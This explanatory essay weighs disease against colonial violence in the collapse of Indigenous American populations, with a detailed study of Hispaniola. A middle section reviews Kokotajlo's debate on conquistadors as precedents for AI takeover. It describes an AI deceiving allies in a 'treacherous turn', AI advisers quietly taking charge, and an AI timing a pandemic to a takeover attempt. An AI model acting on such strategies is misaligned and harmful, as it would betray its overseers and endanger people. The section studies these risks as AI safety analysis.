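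The contrasts do rule out a uniform collapse. The historian Noble David Cook argued in *Born to Die* (1998) that the type of colonial regime seemed to make no difference to the death toll. *New World Demographics*, a Roanoke College web page, says the book was hailed at the time as a challenge to the habit of blaming mainly Spanish cruelty. Cook was right that English and French colonies also had terrible epidemics, but losses ranging from 20 to 98 percent are hard to reconcile with the claim that conditions made no difference. Still, even the lower losses were usually enormous. Jones concedes that the high baseline could reflect shared genetic vulnerability or shared hunger and upheaval, and he calls both positions defensible.

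### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Europeans also died in large numbers when they lived in bad conditions. About 80 percent of the colonists at Jamestown, in Virginia, died between 1607 and 1625, and Jones cites research that attributes the deaths to malnutrition, deficiency diseases and despair. Nearly 40 percent of the Union soldiers who caught smallpox in the American Civil War died of it. American Indian magazine's *The Plague Apocalypse Is Us* reports Crosby's finding that white soldiers in that war died of smallpox at the same rate as Native populations after contact.

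The figure for the soldiers is a case fatality rate, so it shows that camp life could make smallpox deadlier for those who caught it, but most of the army never did. Immunity mainly determines how many people fall ill, and living conditions mainly determine how many of the sick die, so the two effects multiply. The table below uses the infection rates from the final-size equation (45 percent if half the people are immune, 99 percent if nobody is) and assumes for illustration that hunger and neglect raise the case fatality rate from 30 to 50 percent.

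| | Half the people immune | Nobody immune |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the sick die | 13% of the population dies | 30% |
| 50% of the sick die | 22% | 50% |

Loss of immunity alone adds 17 percentage points to the starting 13 percent, and hunger alone adds 9. Together they add 37. The extra 11 points appear only when both causes are present, so there is no neutral way to assign them to one or the other. This makes it hard to claim that colonial violence, or lack of immunity, caused "most" of the deaths from disease. One can still ask how many people would have survived without one of the causes.

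Decker notes that *Beyond Germs* relies heavily on qualitative studies, and that a wider group of contributors, including demographers and infectious disease experts, would have broadened it. Without more quantitative evidence, the book can show that violence and forced labour mattered in many places, but it can't easily rank them against disease.

### Epidemics among people nobody had colonized

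The main reply to the social argument is that some of the worst epidemics struck people who still governed themselves. Ostler accepts that virgin-soil epidemics occurred and cites the smallpox that reduced the Mohegan and Pequot of New England from 16,000 to 3,000 in 1633, several years before the English defeated the Pequot in war. William Bradford, the governor of Plymouth colony, wrote that about 950 of 1,000 people died in one community on the Connecticut River, and that the sick were too weak to make a fire or fetch water for one another. His figure is a colonist's estimate, but colonial rule could not have caused such a disaster.

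Ostler answers that such epidemics were less common than historians once thought. He says that most Native communities in what is now the United States had already been exposed to smallpox by the end of the eighteenth century, and that its later effects depended on social conditions, not previous exposure. But a community's past exposure did not make all its members immune. Wherever smallpox returned only once in a generation, as in Humboldt's Mexico, many people had never had it.

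Some of the social causes also usually came too late to explain how the first invaders won. Missions, reservations, removals and labour drafts usually came after a people had lost a war or signed away its land. They help explain why native populations kept falling and why settlers replaced them. War, slave raids and the hunger that followed could start before a people was defeated. On Hispaniola, forced labour was killing people well before the first recorded smallpox epidemic.

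### Who was responsible

The dispute is heated partly because how the deaths are explained seems to determine who is to blame. If Indigenous people died because they had no immunity, nobody intended their deaths and nobody could have prevented them. The economist Thomas Sowell drew this conclusion when he wrote that "the unwitting spread of diseases is morally neutral". The historian David Stannard objected that writers who focus almost entirely on disease make the destruction of tens of millions of people look inadvertent. Ostler says the virgin-soil thesis gives colonizers an "alibi".

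Jones worries about how the idea of "no immunity" can be used. He doesn't accuse historians of wanting to excuse colonialism, and he notes that many who write of "no immunity" condemn it. White doctors in South Africa attributed tuberculosis among African mine workers to their being "virgin soil" for the disease, which drew attention away from the miners' living and working conditions. People have also used the idea to defend the Aztecs and Incas against the charge that inferior cultures made them easy to conquer. Jones objects that this moves the supposed inferiority from their cultures to their bodies.

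*The Empire of All Maladies*, an essay excerpted on the history website Bunk, also cites the archaeologist Michael Wilcox's complaint about "terminal narratives". These are histories so preoccupied with the disappearance of Indigenous people that they neglect those who survived and resisted.

These objections are about how people use the thesis, and they don't show that it is false. A comforting explanation can be true, and writers who want to condemn colonialism have their own motive for preferring the social account. The cause of death also doesn't settle who was to blame. The US Army did not create the dysentery that killed the Cherokee, but it chose to hold them in camps without clean water. Similarly, the Spaniards could be guilty of invading Mexico unjustly without being guilty of every smallpox death there.

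The legal term "genocide" raises the same problem, because its usual definition requires intent. Steven Katz argues that the word does not fit the Americas, since disease was the main killer and the Spaniards had not planned it. Browning disagrees. He proposes the term "systemic genocide" for cases in which no identifiable planner intends to destroy a people, but invasion, dispossession and disease together make its destruction foreseeable and the authorities fail to stop it. His example of planned genocide is the Holocaust.

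On this view, responsibility depends on what the rulers knew and could have changed. The Spaniards of 1520 did not know what smallpox would do in Mexico. Three centuries later, a British colonial secretary acknowledged that the Tasmanians would soon be extinct if the colonists' practices continued. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", held both the British government and the settlers guilty because the practices continued.

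## The dispute over conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Some people doubt that an AI could take over the world. They argue that a new AI would begin in one laboratory with little money and no army, so it would need almost godlike powers to defeat the rest of humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) offered the conquistadors as counterexamples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He warned that he was not a historian, and that a few cases could suggest something about AI but not prove it.

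Kokotajlo later used the name "China argument" for one version of the reasoning he opposed. The argument is that China is far more capable than any one person yet cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any person to do so. He thinks this misunderstands conquest, because some conquerors started out much weaker than the societies they took over.

### From three conquerors to AI

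Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew an empire of several million people in about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its strategic ports. In Kokotajlo's account, he had succeeded by 1513.

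All three commanded a tiny share of the world's resources, had a lot to learn about the places they invaded, and quarrelled with their own side. Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. All three had better weapons than their opponents, but Kokotajlo does not think the gap was huge. Aztec warriors could kill a man in steel armour, and Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did in several battles.

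Kokotajlo doubts that technology was enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo does not expect they would have conquered it. He attributes the rest of the Spaniards' success to strategic and diplomatic cunning, such as knowing whom to recruit and which promises they could break. He thinks this skill came mostly from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés's capture of the Aztec ruler, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders.

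An AI with a similar edge might not need new physical technology. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattacks and persuasion could be enough. It would not have to fight all of humanity either. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two human factions in which the side that relies on AI advisers wins, then finds that the advisers are in charge. He concludes only that a takeover by a small AI in "mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people think.

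He also sees the conquests as precedents for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it can win. Pizarro promised that he came in peace and then ambushed the Inca emperor. After the fall of the Aztec capital, the Spaniards broke their treaties with the Indigenous allies who had helped them take it.

Three successes could be luck. Kokotajlo answers that all three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. He had also predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that he would find a similar one elsewhere, and then found Afonso. But looking only for successful conquerors cannot show how often such attempts fail. An audience member asked him about failures at his June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered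 around the Americas, found little and starved, and thought there had probably been failed attempts on India too. He had not counted the failures in India, which would matter more, because expeditions that never found an empire do not test whether a small force could defeat one.

In the original post, Kokotajlo also writes that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less. This holds only if nothing else helped them. He mentions the epidemics in Mexico and Peru but does not include them in his explanation of the conquests.

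### The objection that disease did the work

Readers noticed the omission at once, and Kokotajlo credits two of them, Matthew Barnett and a commenter called Lucy.ea8. Barnett cited Crosby, Diamond and the journalist Charles Mann as evidence that historians attribute the conquests mainly to disease. He argued that smallpox had destroyed the Aztec chain of command before the final attack. In Peru, an epidemic that he identified as smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

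Barnett also compared the Americas with Africa. Many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas, yet Europeans conquered most of them only in the late nineteenth century. He attributed the difference to disease, since Africans were immune to the infections that devastated the Americas, while Europeans in Africa needed quinine, a drug against malaria.

Another commenter in the discussion attributed about 80 percent of the conquest of the Incas to disease and 20 percent to other factors. The commenter gave no calculation, and an exact split makes little sense when an epidemic and an invasion each make the other more effective. The figure is best read as a claim that disease mattered much more than anything else. Some historians' accounts are just as emphatic. According to a summary of Cook's *Born to Die*, a handful of Europeans conquered the New World "not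 by the sword, but by deadly disease".

Barnett accepted that small groups sometimes take over large regions, but he denied that a slight advantage in weapons or strategy is often enough by itself. He argued that if one tribe were immune to a disease that was killing everyone else, it could take over the land whatever its technology. On this view, the conquistadors' success is evidence about the effects of pandemics, and people worried about AI should study whether an AI could create a pandemic.

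### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo's most direct reply concerns timing. When a colleague reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter claimed that disease had weakened the Aztecs before Cortés arrived and recommended Mann's book *1493*. Kokotajlo read the book and found one sentence supporting the claim, but in the book's fuller account, smallpox arrived after Cortés had fled the Aztec capital. By then Cortés had ruled for months through a captive emperor and had found allies in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs.

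Kokotajlo also pointed out that smallpox struck the Spaniards' Indigenous allies. By his figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs in the final assault on the capital. An epidemic that halved both Indigenous armies would not have changed the odds between them, but it would have roughly doubled the Spaniards' share of their own alliance. It could therefore have affected who ruled afterwards much more than who won the war. Kokotajlo himself wondered whether disease had enabled the Spaniards to betray their allies, and Barnett made the related point that only the Spaniards prospered in the end.

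Kokotajlo's other main reply is to point to Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war in his campaigns. Barnett objected that Afonso took trading ports rather than whole civilizations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca, one of the ports, was a city-state with a much larger population and army than Afonso had.

The longest exchange was about numbers. Kokotajlo described the Aztecs and Incas as roughly 10,000 times the size of the forces that defeated them. He argued that even if disease had reduced their strength by 90 percent, they would still have had a 1,000 to 1 advantage, which would make their defeat almost as remarkable. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses much more than 90 percent of its power, because it can no longer organize itself. A third participant took Barnett to mean that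 such a society loses 99.9 percent of its power or more, and Kokotajlo agreed that this fairly described their disagreement.

The difference is easier to see as a formula. Let N be the initial ratio of strength, d the share of people who die, and c the share of the survivors' normal strength that they can still organize and use. The ratio left is:

N × (1 − d) × c

With N = 10,000 and d = 0.9, Kokotajlo's assumption that c is close to 1 leaves odds of about 1,000 to 1. Barnett's 99.9 percent loss means that c is 0.01, which leaves odds of 10 to 1. In a comment that appears to be his, posted under the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that anyone comparing the two sides' equipment on paper would have expected the Spaniards to beat a force about ten times their size. If Barnett is right about c, the conquests are about what one would have predicted, and Kokotajlo's argument loses the surprising result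 it depends on.

Neither of them could measure c. The 90 percent figure is also too high for d because it covers about a century of losses. Kokotajlo later put the immediate loss nearer to 50 percent. Barnett's argument still holds with this correction if c was low enough, and he gave several reasons to think it was. An invasion tends to unite people, whereas a disease spreads within a society and may set its members against each other. The Aztecs and Incas had no germ theory and may have blamed one another or their gods. Many survivors would also have been disabled. Kokotajlo accepted these points as evidence for Barnett's view.

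His comparison with the Black Death was weaker. He argued that it killed a comparable share of Europeans, yet no small band of adventurers seized a European kingdom as a result. But plague killed potential invaders as readily as defenders, so it gave neither side an advantage. Europe's experience shows that states can survive an epidemic on that scale, but not that they can survive one while a hostile and largely immune army is in the country.

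His reply about Africa is logically sound. If disease kept Europeans out, their failure to conquer the continent does not count against his theory. If they had been healthy there and had still failed, their weapons and cunning would not have been enough, and their American victories would look like luck. But the reply also creates a problem for him, because if disease could hold off Europeans for centuries despite their advantages, it was powerful enough to have mattered a great deal in the Americas as well.

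### The concession and its withdrawal

Kokotajlo suspected that if disease was part of the explanation, it worked by "sowing chaos that the conquistadors could exploit". He partly conceded the point by adding a caveat to the original post's claim, that a small force could conquer large parts of the world "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He did not think this weakened the argument much, because civil wars and ordinary wars are common and also cause disorder.

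Barnett thought the caveat made the claim much less interesting. If a small group can seize a society only when it is in complete disarray, the important question is what caused the disarray. It is far from obvious that a powerful AI would appear in such a world.

Before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, Kokotajlo published predictions of what he would conclude. He thought he was 80 percent likely to conclude that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the disease. After reading the book, he concluded that the chance was definitely above 10 percent and possibly above 50. He also concluded, as he had expected, that disease mattered to Pizarro mostly because it reduced the number of native troops and started a civil war.

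Publishing the predictions was good practice, but the test was weak. Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and one reader complained that the criteria were vague. He had expected to find passages in which disease helped the Spaniards keep control after their victory. He reported "probably not", but admitted that he might have forgotten to look.

The threshold of 10 percent was also very low. Suppose, for illustration, that Cortés's chance of winning was 90 percent with the epidemic and w without it, and that the epidemic never turned a victory into a defeat. Given that he won, the probability that he needed the epidemic is:

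(0.9 − w) / 0.9

This is 89 percent if w is 10 percent, and 44 percent if w is 50 percent. Kokotajlo's own range is therefore compatible with disease having probably been decisive in Mexico. But his argument requires only that a small force can *sometimes* win such a war without an epidemic, and a 10 percent chance would be enough for that. He and Barnett were partly answering different questions, since Barnett wanted to explain the actual outcome.

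Another reader doubted that Prescott was a good guide and recommended recent historians who question whether the Spaniards conquered these regions in the usual sense. On this account, the Spaniards toppled two young, unpopular empires with help from local allies, then controlled most of the population only loosely for a long time. Kokotajlo replied that the decisive moment is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. He worries that humans might similarly lose the ability to remove a dangerous AI system long before they feel the full effects.

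In the June talk he said his overall opinion had not changed. He argued that takeover is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror does this by defeating rivals one at a time and becoming the ruler people accept because they expect others to. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. If every success doubled the force, 500 men would become 128,000 after eight successes, which is within Kokotajlo's range for Cortés's allied army in 1521. If each success lost more support than it gained, the force would dwindle away.

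One participant in the discussion of the talk concluded that once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage is. Kokotajlo agreed. This is a better model than a ratio of strengths, and it makes the role of disease more precise, because an epidemic would be decisive if it carried the invaders over the threshold. Another participant asked why, then, nobody had ever built a world empire. Kokotajlo answered that distance, language and weakening loyalty make large empires harder to hold. Those limits might be weaker for an AI, but the history of the conquistadors provides no evidence of that.

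After reading three books by historians, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat about chaos and wrote that his original claims were correct. He repeated this in a later review of the post and said that people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had found the post useful. He thought the question still mattered because many people he respected continued to believe that an AI would need enormous powers to take over. He cited Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI as an example. Carlsmith gave such a system only a 40 percent chance of taking over, even if it had escaped and caused a trillion dollars of damage.

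### Was the advantage really modest?

Some critics attacked the argument from the opposite side. One commenter quoted a military historian who thinks Indigenous armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. On this view, steel, horses, disciplined formations, ocean-going ships or disease would each probably have been enough for the Europeans to win, and a Roman legion could have done much the same if it had been able to cross the Atlantic.

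If this is right, the conquerors did not need disease to win, but the conquests are also no evidence of what a small advantage can do. They show that a few people with a very large advantage can win, which hardly anyone disputes. Someone at the talk asked Kokotajlo a similar question about armour that Aztec weapons supposedly could not pierce. He replied that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that Cortés's men were nearly wiped out several times.

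### Three positions and the facts they need

Barnett argues that the analogy fails because it attributes the effects of disease to skill and technology. Kokotajlo's main argument is that the analogy holds because disease was not necessary for the conquests. His fallback is that it holds even if disease was necessary, because an AI could find or create something with a similar effect.

Barnett's position and Kokotajlo's main one disagree about history, and the table lists the answers that would favour each.

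| Historical question | Disease was necessary | Disease was not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| How far had Cortés got before smallpox arrived? | Not far enough to win | Far enough to have had a good chance anyway |
| Whom did the epidemic in Mexico weaken? | The Aztecs much more than Cortés's allies | Both sides about equally, or neither very much |
| Why did Indigenous peoples join the Spaniards? | Epidemics had broken the old rulers' authority | They already resented those rulers |
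| What caused the Inca civil war? | The deaths of the emperor and his heir from an introduced disease | A succession dispute that could have happened without one |
| How did Europeans do where disease gave them no advantage? | They failed or gained only small footholds | They won comparable victories, as Afonso did |

Historians disagree about how severe the Mexican epidemic was. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1995) reports Francis Brooks's claim that the 1520 outbreak was "a mild attack of smallpox" with little lasting effect. If Brooks is right, disease can hardly have decided the war in Mexico, though it could still have done so in Peru.

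Kokotajlo's fallback is compatible with every answer in the middle column, but it depends on how disease helped. If the epidemic in Peru mattered because it killed an emperor and split his empire, an assassination or an ordinary civil war might have had the same effect. But very few other events could replace the epidemics if they mattered because they disabled most of a population within weeks and left the invaders healthy. Kokotajlo also has to specify whether the attacker must cause the disorder. The Spaniards did not plan the epidemics, and an AI might likewise benefit from a crisis it had not caused, but its success would then depend partly on luck. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might instead arrange a pandemic to coincide with its takeover attempt. The conquistadors could not do this, so their history provides no evidence of how well it would work.

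## Hispaniola before smallpox, 1492 to 1518

Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, was the first place in the Americas that Europeans conquered, and it is the best test of whether an Indigenous population could collapse without smallpox. The Spaniards had subdued the island by about 1504. Most of the Taíno, the people Columbus met there, had died by December 1518, when the first smallpox epidemic that historians can securely document on the island began.

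### From the first colony to the smallpox epidemic

Columbus left a few dozen men on the island in January 1493. When he returned late that year with 17 ships and about 1,500 people, the men were all dead. He founded a town on the north coast and demanded gold from the Taíno. He believed that 50,000 commoners lived in Cibao, the gold-bearing region, and required them to deliver tribute every four lunar months. They delivered nothing, and by October 1495 he was reporting a famine. According to *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola* (Cook 2002), he later wrote that hunger and need had killed more than two-thirds of them.

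Columbus blamed the famine on the Taíno, writing that they had destroyed their crops to starve the Spaniards out and that the rains failed when they replanted. Cook suspects that Columbus mistook the routine burning of fields before planting for sabotage, and that many Taíno were too ill to plant or harvest. The settlers also took food by force and hunted out much of the edible wildlife.

In 1502 a new governor, Nicolás de Ovando, arrived with about 2,500 colonists, more than 1,000 of whom soon died of fever and hunger. His troops killed many chiefs at Xaraguá, in the west, and defeated the people of Higüey, in the east. The colonists then relied increasingly on the encomienda, a Spanish grant of Indigenous people's labour or tribute to a colonist. *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (Livi Bacci, 2003) reports that a third of the able-bodied men worked in the gold mines, for up to ten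 months a year. The authorities redistributed the workers several times, so colonists who expected to lose their workers had little reason to spare them.

In the distribution of 1514, officials assigned 362 chiefs and their people to colonists. They moved 30 of the chiefs to another district and divided the followers of 37 others among several masters. On average, a chief now had only about 70 people.

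In 1517 the Jeronymite friars who had taken over the administration held an inquiry into the Taíno decline. They then moved the survivors into about thirty villages. Smallpox broke out just as the men were about to leave for the mines. In January 1519 the friars told the king that almost a third of the Taíno had died and that more were dying, while only a few Spaniards had fallen ill and none had died. This is the island's first clear disease asymmetry, and it came some 14 years after the conquest.

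In 1548 the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo thought fewer than 500 Taíno were left. But some Taíno had had children with Spaniards and Africans. *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2020) attributes about 6 percent of the ancestry of people in the Dominican Republic today to the islands' original inhabitants.

### How fast the population fell

The encyclopedia article *Taino (Arawak) Indians* gives the official figures for 1508, 1510 and 1514. The figure for 1517 comes from a Franciscan who testified at the inquiry.

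| Year | Taíno on Hispaniola | Average change per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1508 | 60,000 | |
| 1510 | 33,523 | −25% |
| 1514 | 26,334 | −6% |
| 1517 | about 20,000 | −9% |

If these figures are right, the island lost two-thirds of its people between 1508 and 1517, whatever its population had been in 1492. The 1508 figure, a round number from the royal treasurer, is the least reliable. The later counts may also have missed people who had fled to the mountains, so some of the apparent deaths between 1508 and 1510 may be escapes. From 1510 to 1517 the population still fell by 40 percent, or about 7 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in less than ten years. The true decline may have been faster, because the later counts may include captives from other islands.

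The collapse was therefore well under way before smallpox arrived. The size of the decline by 1508 is harder to establish because it depends on the population in 1492.

### From 60,000 to eight million

Modern estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to over eight million. The highest come from Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah. Other scholars have criticized both their sources and their statistics. Columbus called the Taíno innumerable, but he wanted to impress the monarchs who paid for his voyages. Las Casas gave figures between one million and 3.5 million, but he did not arrive until 1502 and was trying to protect the survivors.

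Livi Bacci estimated Hispaniola's population in 1492 from the number of people its crops could feed, the number of workers needed to produce the recorded gold, and the number of villages. Chiefs inherited their office, so he assumed that the 362 chiefs of 1514 had about as many predecessors in 1492, each with a village of several hundred people. He considers 200,000 to 300,000 people most likely, and anything below 100,000 or above 400,000 improbable. The count of chiefs may make his estimate too low, since war and famine could have wiped out whole villages before 1514.

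The starting figure determines how fast the population must have fallen before 1508:

| People in 1492 | Annual loss needed to reach 60,000 in 1508 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 250,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 16% |
| 8 million | 26% |

If the starting population was 250,000, the early decline was only slightly faster than the decline of 1510 to 1517 and needs no special explanation. If it was eight million, a quarter of the population would have had to disappear every year for 16 years, which is hard to explain without a series of enormous, unrecorded epidemics. The high estimates therefore make such epidemics seem necessary, but they are not evidence that any took place.

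### Evidence from ancient DNA

Fernandes and colleagues estimated the effective population size using DNA from 174 ancient people, most of them from the Caribbean islands, and 89 previously published genomes. A person whose parents share a recent ancestor inherits some identical stretches of DNA from both. In a small population most parents are distantly related, so these stretches are common. Their number and length imply an effective size of 500 to 1,500 for people at the later, pottery-using sites.

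This is a minimum because people may have married mainly within their own district. To find a maximum, Fernandes and colleagues looked for long shared stretches on the X chromosomes of men from different parts of Hispaniola and Puerto Rico. They estimated an effective size of 3,082 for the two islands together, with a range of 1,530 to 8,150. This is a maximum because limited movement between places reduces sharing and makes the population look larger than it was.

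The head count of a human population is typically three to ten times its effective size. Multiplying by ten gives about 31,000 people for the central estimate and 81,500 for the top of the range. The geneticists conclude that estimates in the hundreds of thousands are too large.

In *The Myth of Millions*, the historian Fernlund infers from the DNA that about 30,000 people lived on Hispaniola in 1492. This is very hard to reconcile with official figures of 60,000 in 1508 and 33,523 in 1510, after years of famine and war. Even 81,500 people on the two islands together would leave room for few deaths before 1508. Either the Spanish figures are too high or the multiplier of ten is too low. Livi Bacci's estimate would require a much larger multiplier, since 250,000 is 31 times the highest effective size in the range and 81 times the central one.

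The multiplier is the weakest step. It comes from other human populations, and nobody has measured it for the Taíno. It can also be misleading if the population had been growing. The X-chromosome estimate reflects roughly the 20 generations before the sampled people lived, and an effective size over many generations behaves roughly like a harmonic mean, in which small values count most. Suppose the effective size was 2,000 for ten generations and 10,000 for the next ten. The average is:

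2 ÷ (1/2,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 3,300

This is close to the central estimate, although by the end the effective size was 10,000 and the head count could have been 100,000. Many of the people in the study also lived centuries before 1492, so their DNA cannot show whether the population grew later.

A genome from the Bahamas, published in 2018, seems to conflict with this picture, but one genome from another group of islands cannot support an estimate in the millions for Hispaniola. It came from a woman who lived about 1,000 years ago and belonged to the Lucayans, a Taíno people. The geneticists who sequenced it found no recent inbreeding and a relatively large effective population size. "Large" is relative, though, and Fernandes and colleagues describe their own estimates for individual sites as similar to earlier ones.

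The DNA is strong evidence against millions of people but weaker evidence against 100,000 or 200,000.

### Livi Bacci's case against disease as the main cause

Livi Bacci accepts that new diseases explain much of the decline elsewhere in the Americas. But he finds no record of a deadly epidemic on Hispaniola before 1518, although friars, officials and settlers wrote a great deal about why the Taíno were dying. They mostly blamed the hunt for gold and the encomienda. In *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, a later article on Spanish America as a whole, Livi‐Bacci (2006) reports that contemporaries did mention disease, but only as one cause among several.

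He also calculates how much damage smallpox could do by itself. Suppose everyone catches it in the first outbreak and half of them die. The survivors are immune, so when it returns ten years later it can infect only children born since. If these children make up a third of the population and half of them die, the population falls by a further sixth. A town of 1,000 people shrinks to 500, then 417, then 348. Even on these extreme assumptions, three outbreaks in 20 years would shrink the population by 65 percent. By comparison, if Hispaniola had 250,000 people in 1492, it lost about 92 percent of them in 25 years.

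Food is central to Livi Bacci's alternative explanation. The Taíno grew little more than they ate, so Spaniards and miners had to live on food that other people needed. He imagines 150,000 Taíno in 1502, 12,000 of them in the mines, and 3,000 Spaniards who each ate or wasted three Taíno rations. He concludes that the rest of the population lost 36 percent of its food. But his formula subtracts both the food the Spaniards ate and the food of the Taíno who grew it, and those farmers had needed to eat before the Spaniards came. A simpler balance is:

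Food grown: 150,000 − 12,000 = 138,000 rations

Left for the Taíno: 138,000 − 9,000 = 129,000 rations

This is a cut of 14 percent, which is dangerous for people without reserves but much less than he claims. The same method suggests that the 1,500 Spaniards of 1493 would have eaten only about 2 percent of the food of 250,000 people. They could have stripped the districts where they stayed of food, but what they ate cannot by itself explain the famine of 1495. Failed rains, abandoned fields or sickness must also have contributed.

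Fernlund treats the low Taíno population as support for the view that disease was the main killer, but the DNA evidence he relies on concerns population size and ancestry, not causes of death. A small population makes the collapse easier to explain without an epidemic, because fewer Taíno would have shared the burden of feeding the Spaniards and working in the mines. If only 30,000 Taíno had lived on the island, 3,000 Spaniards would have taken 30 percent of their food even if nobody had worked in the mines.

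Livi Bacci's best evidence is that the Taíno had few children. Children under 14 made up only about 10 percent of the Taíno counted in 1514, compared with the third or so that is normal in a stable premodern population. Cook's figures for the same count are even lower, with 1,592 young children among 25,303 people. The officials who made the count may have missed some children who were too young to work, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap. In the towns of Concepción and Puerto Plata there were only eight women for every ten men, probably because Spaniards had taken many Taíno women as concubines. Men also spent most of the year at the mines, away from their wives.

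Still, a lack of births cannot explain the whole decline. Perhaps 3 or 4 percent of a premodern population died in a normal year, so without any births it would have shrunk by that much. The Taíno population fell by about 7 percent a year between 1510 and 1517, so people were dying at about twice the normal rate or more. Enslavement, which Reséndez emphasizes, could have raised the death rate this much through overwork and hunger, but infection was probably still the immediate cause of many deaths. Livi Bacci himself thinks new diseases raised the death rate before 1518 without causing major outbreaks.

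### Could earlier epidemics have gone unrecorded?

Cook replies that the lack of written evidence proves little about the 1490s, because many Spaniards were ill and dying themselves and had little interest in recording what the Taíno were dying of. The physician on the second voyage reported that a third of the colonists fell ill within four or five days. Oviedo later claimed that at least half of the Spaniards died within three years and that the Taíno dead were too many to count.

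The medical historian Francisco Guerra argued in 1985 that this sickness was influenza. He traced it to eight sows the fleet had taken aboard in the Canary Islands, and he considered it the main cause of the Taíno collapse. Cook rejects the diagnosis. The accounts describe fever and exhaustion, which fit many illnesses, but don't mention the catarrh that Spaniards of the time associated with influenza. Guerra later suggested that typhus was also present, but body lice spread typhus, and the Taíno bathed often and wore almost no clothes.

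Cook thinks dysentery from contaminated water may have affected both the Spaniards and the Taíno. If so, the illness gave the Spaniards no obvious advantage. It would have been an epidemic without the gap in acquired immunity that Crosby's argument depends on.

Cook himself suggests that smallpox caused an early virgin-soil epidemic. In copies of his letters found in the 1980s, Columbus mentions the Taíno interpreters he was bringing home from Spain. He wrote that one he put ashore in November 1493 "had not died as the others from smallpox" around the time the fleet left Cádiz. The physician wrote that five of the seven interpreters died on the way and the other two barely survived.

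The virus was therefore probably aboard, but the voyage took two months. Cook uses a model in which a patient incubates smallpox for 12 days and is then infectious for 14. For anyone to be infectious on arrival, someone infectious at Cádiz would have had to infect a second person, who then infected a third. This is possible, since some of the young Europeans on the ships had probably never had the disease. Contaminated clothing could also have carried the virus ashore. But Cook acknowledges that nobody has found a direct mention of smallpox among the Taíno in 1493 or 1494.

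The epidemic of 1518 is a reason to doubt that smallpox had swept the island earlier. Cook suggests that smallpox in 1493 would explain the long gap before the next outbreak, because the disease could not spread widely again until a new generation without immunity had been born. Yet in 1514 about nine-tenths of the Taíno were 14 or older, so a large share of those alive in 1518 must have been born before 1493. If they had survived smallpox as children or young adults, they would have been immune, which makes it hard to explain how almost a third of the whole population died within weeks. A local outbreak in 1493 remains possible, as does a general epidemic of some other disease.

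Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, an official who came to Hispaniola in about 1504, gave better evidence that infection mattered. He told the 1517 inquiry that most of the Taíno women who had married Spaniards were dead, although they did no hard work, ate well and slept in beds. He also said that villages without mines lost as many people as those that sent men to dig. If this is true, overwork in the mines cannot have been the main cause of death. But Ayllón wanted to make the encomienda permanent, so he had a motive to play down the harm it did. He also named wounds as the most common medical complaint among the Taíno.

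Cook ultimately blames a combination of overwork, hunger, bad water, disease and war, so he and Livi Bacci disagree mainly about how much each cause contributed. On the present evidence, Livi Bacci has the better case for the years after 1508, when the decline was steady and there were many observers. The 1490s are much less certain, since famine and infection could each have started the other.

### The colonists' lost workforce

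The Spaniards already controlled Hispaniola, and the deaths did not help them keep it. The deaths ruined the economy the colonists were trying to build, because both gold mining and the food supply depended on Taíno labour. As the Taíno died and more settlers arrived, each surviving Taíno had to support more Spaniards. On Livi Bacci's assumptions, there was one Spaniard for every 50 Taíno in 1502 and about one for every five by 1517.

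At the 1517 inquiry, the Franciscan Pedro Mexía predicted that the remaining 20,000 Taíno would grow to 100,000 in 20 years if the colonists freed them, but would fall to 2,000 if the encomienda continued. The first prediction was impossible because it required growth of more than 8 percent a year. The second required a decline of about 11 percent a year, not much faster than the existing decline. Most colonists who testified thought the Taíno could not live freely. The friars' compromise was to move the Taíno into villages, but the men were still sent to the mines.

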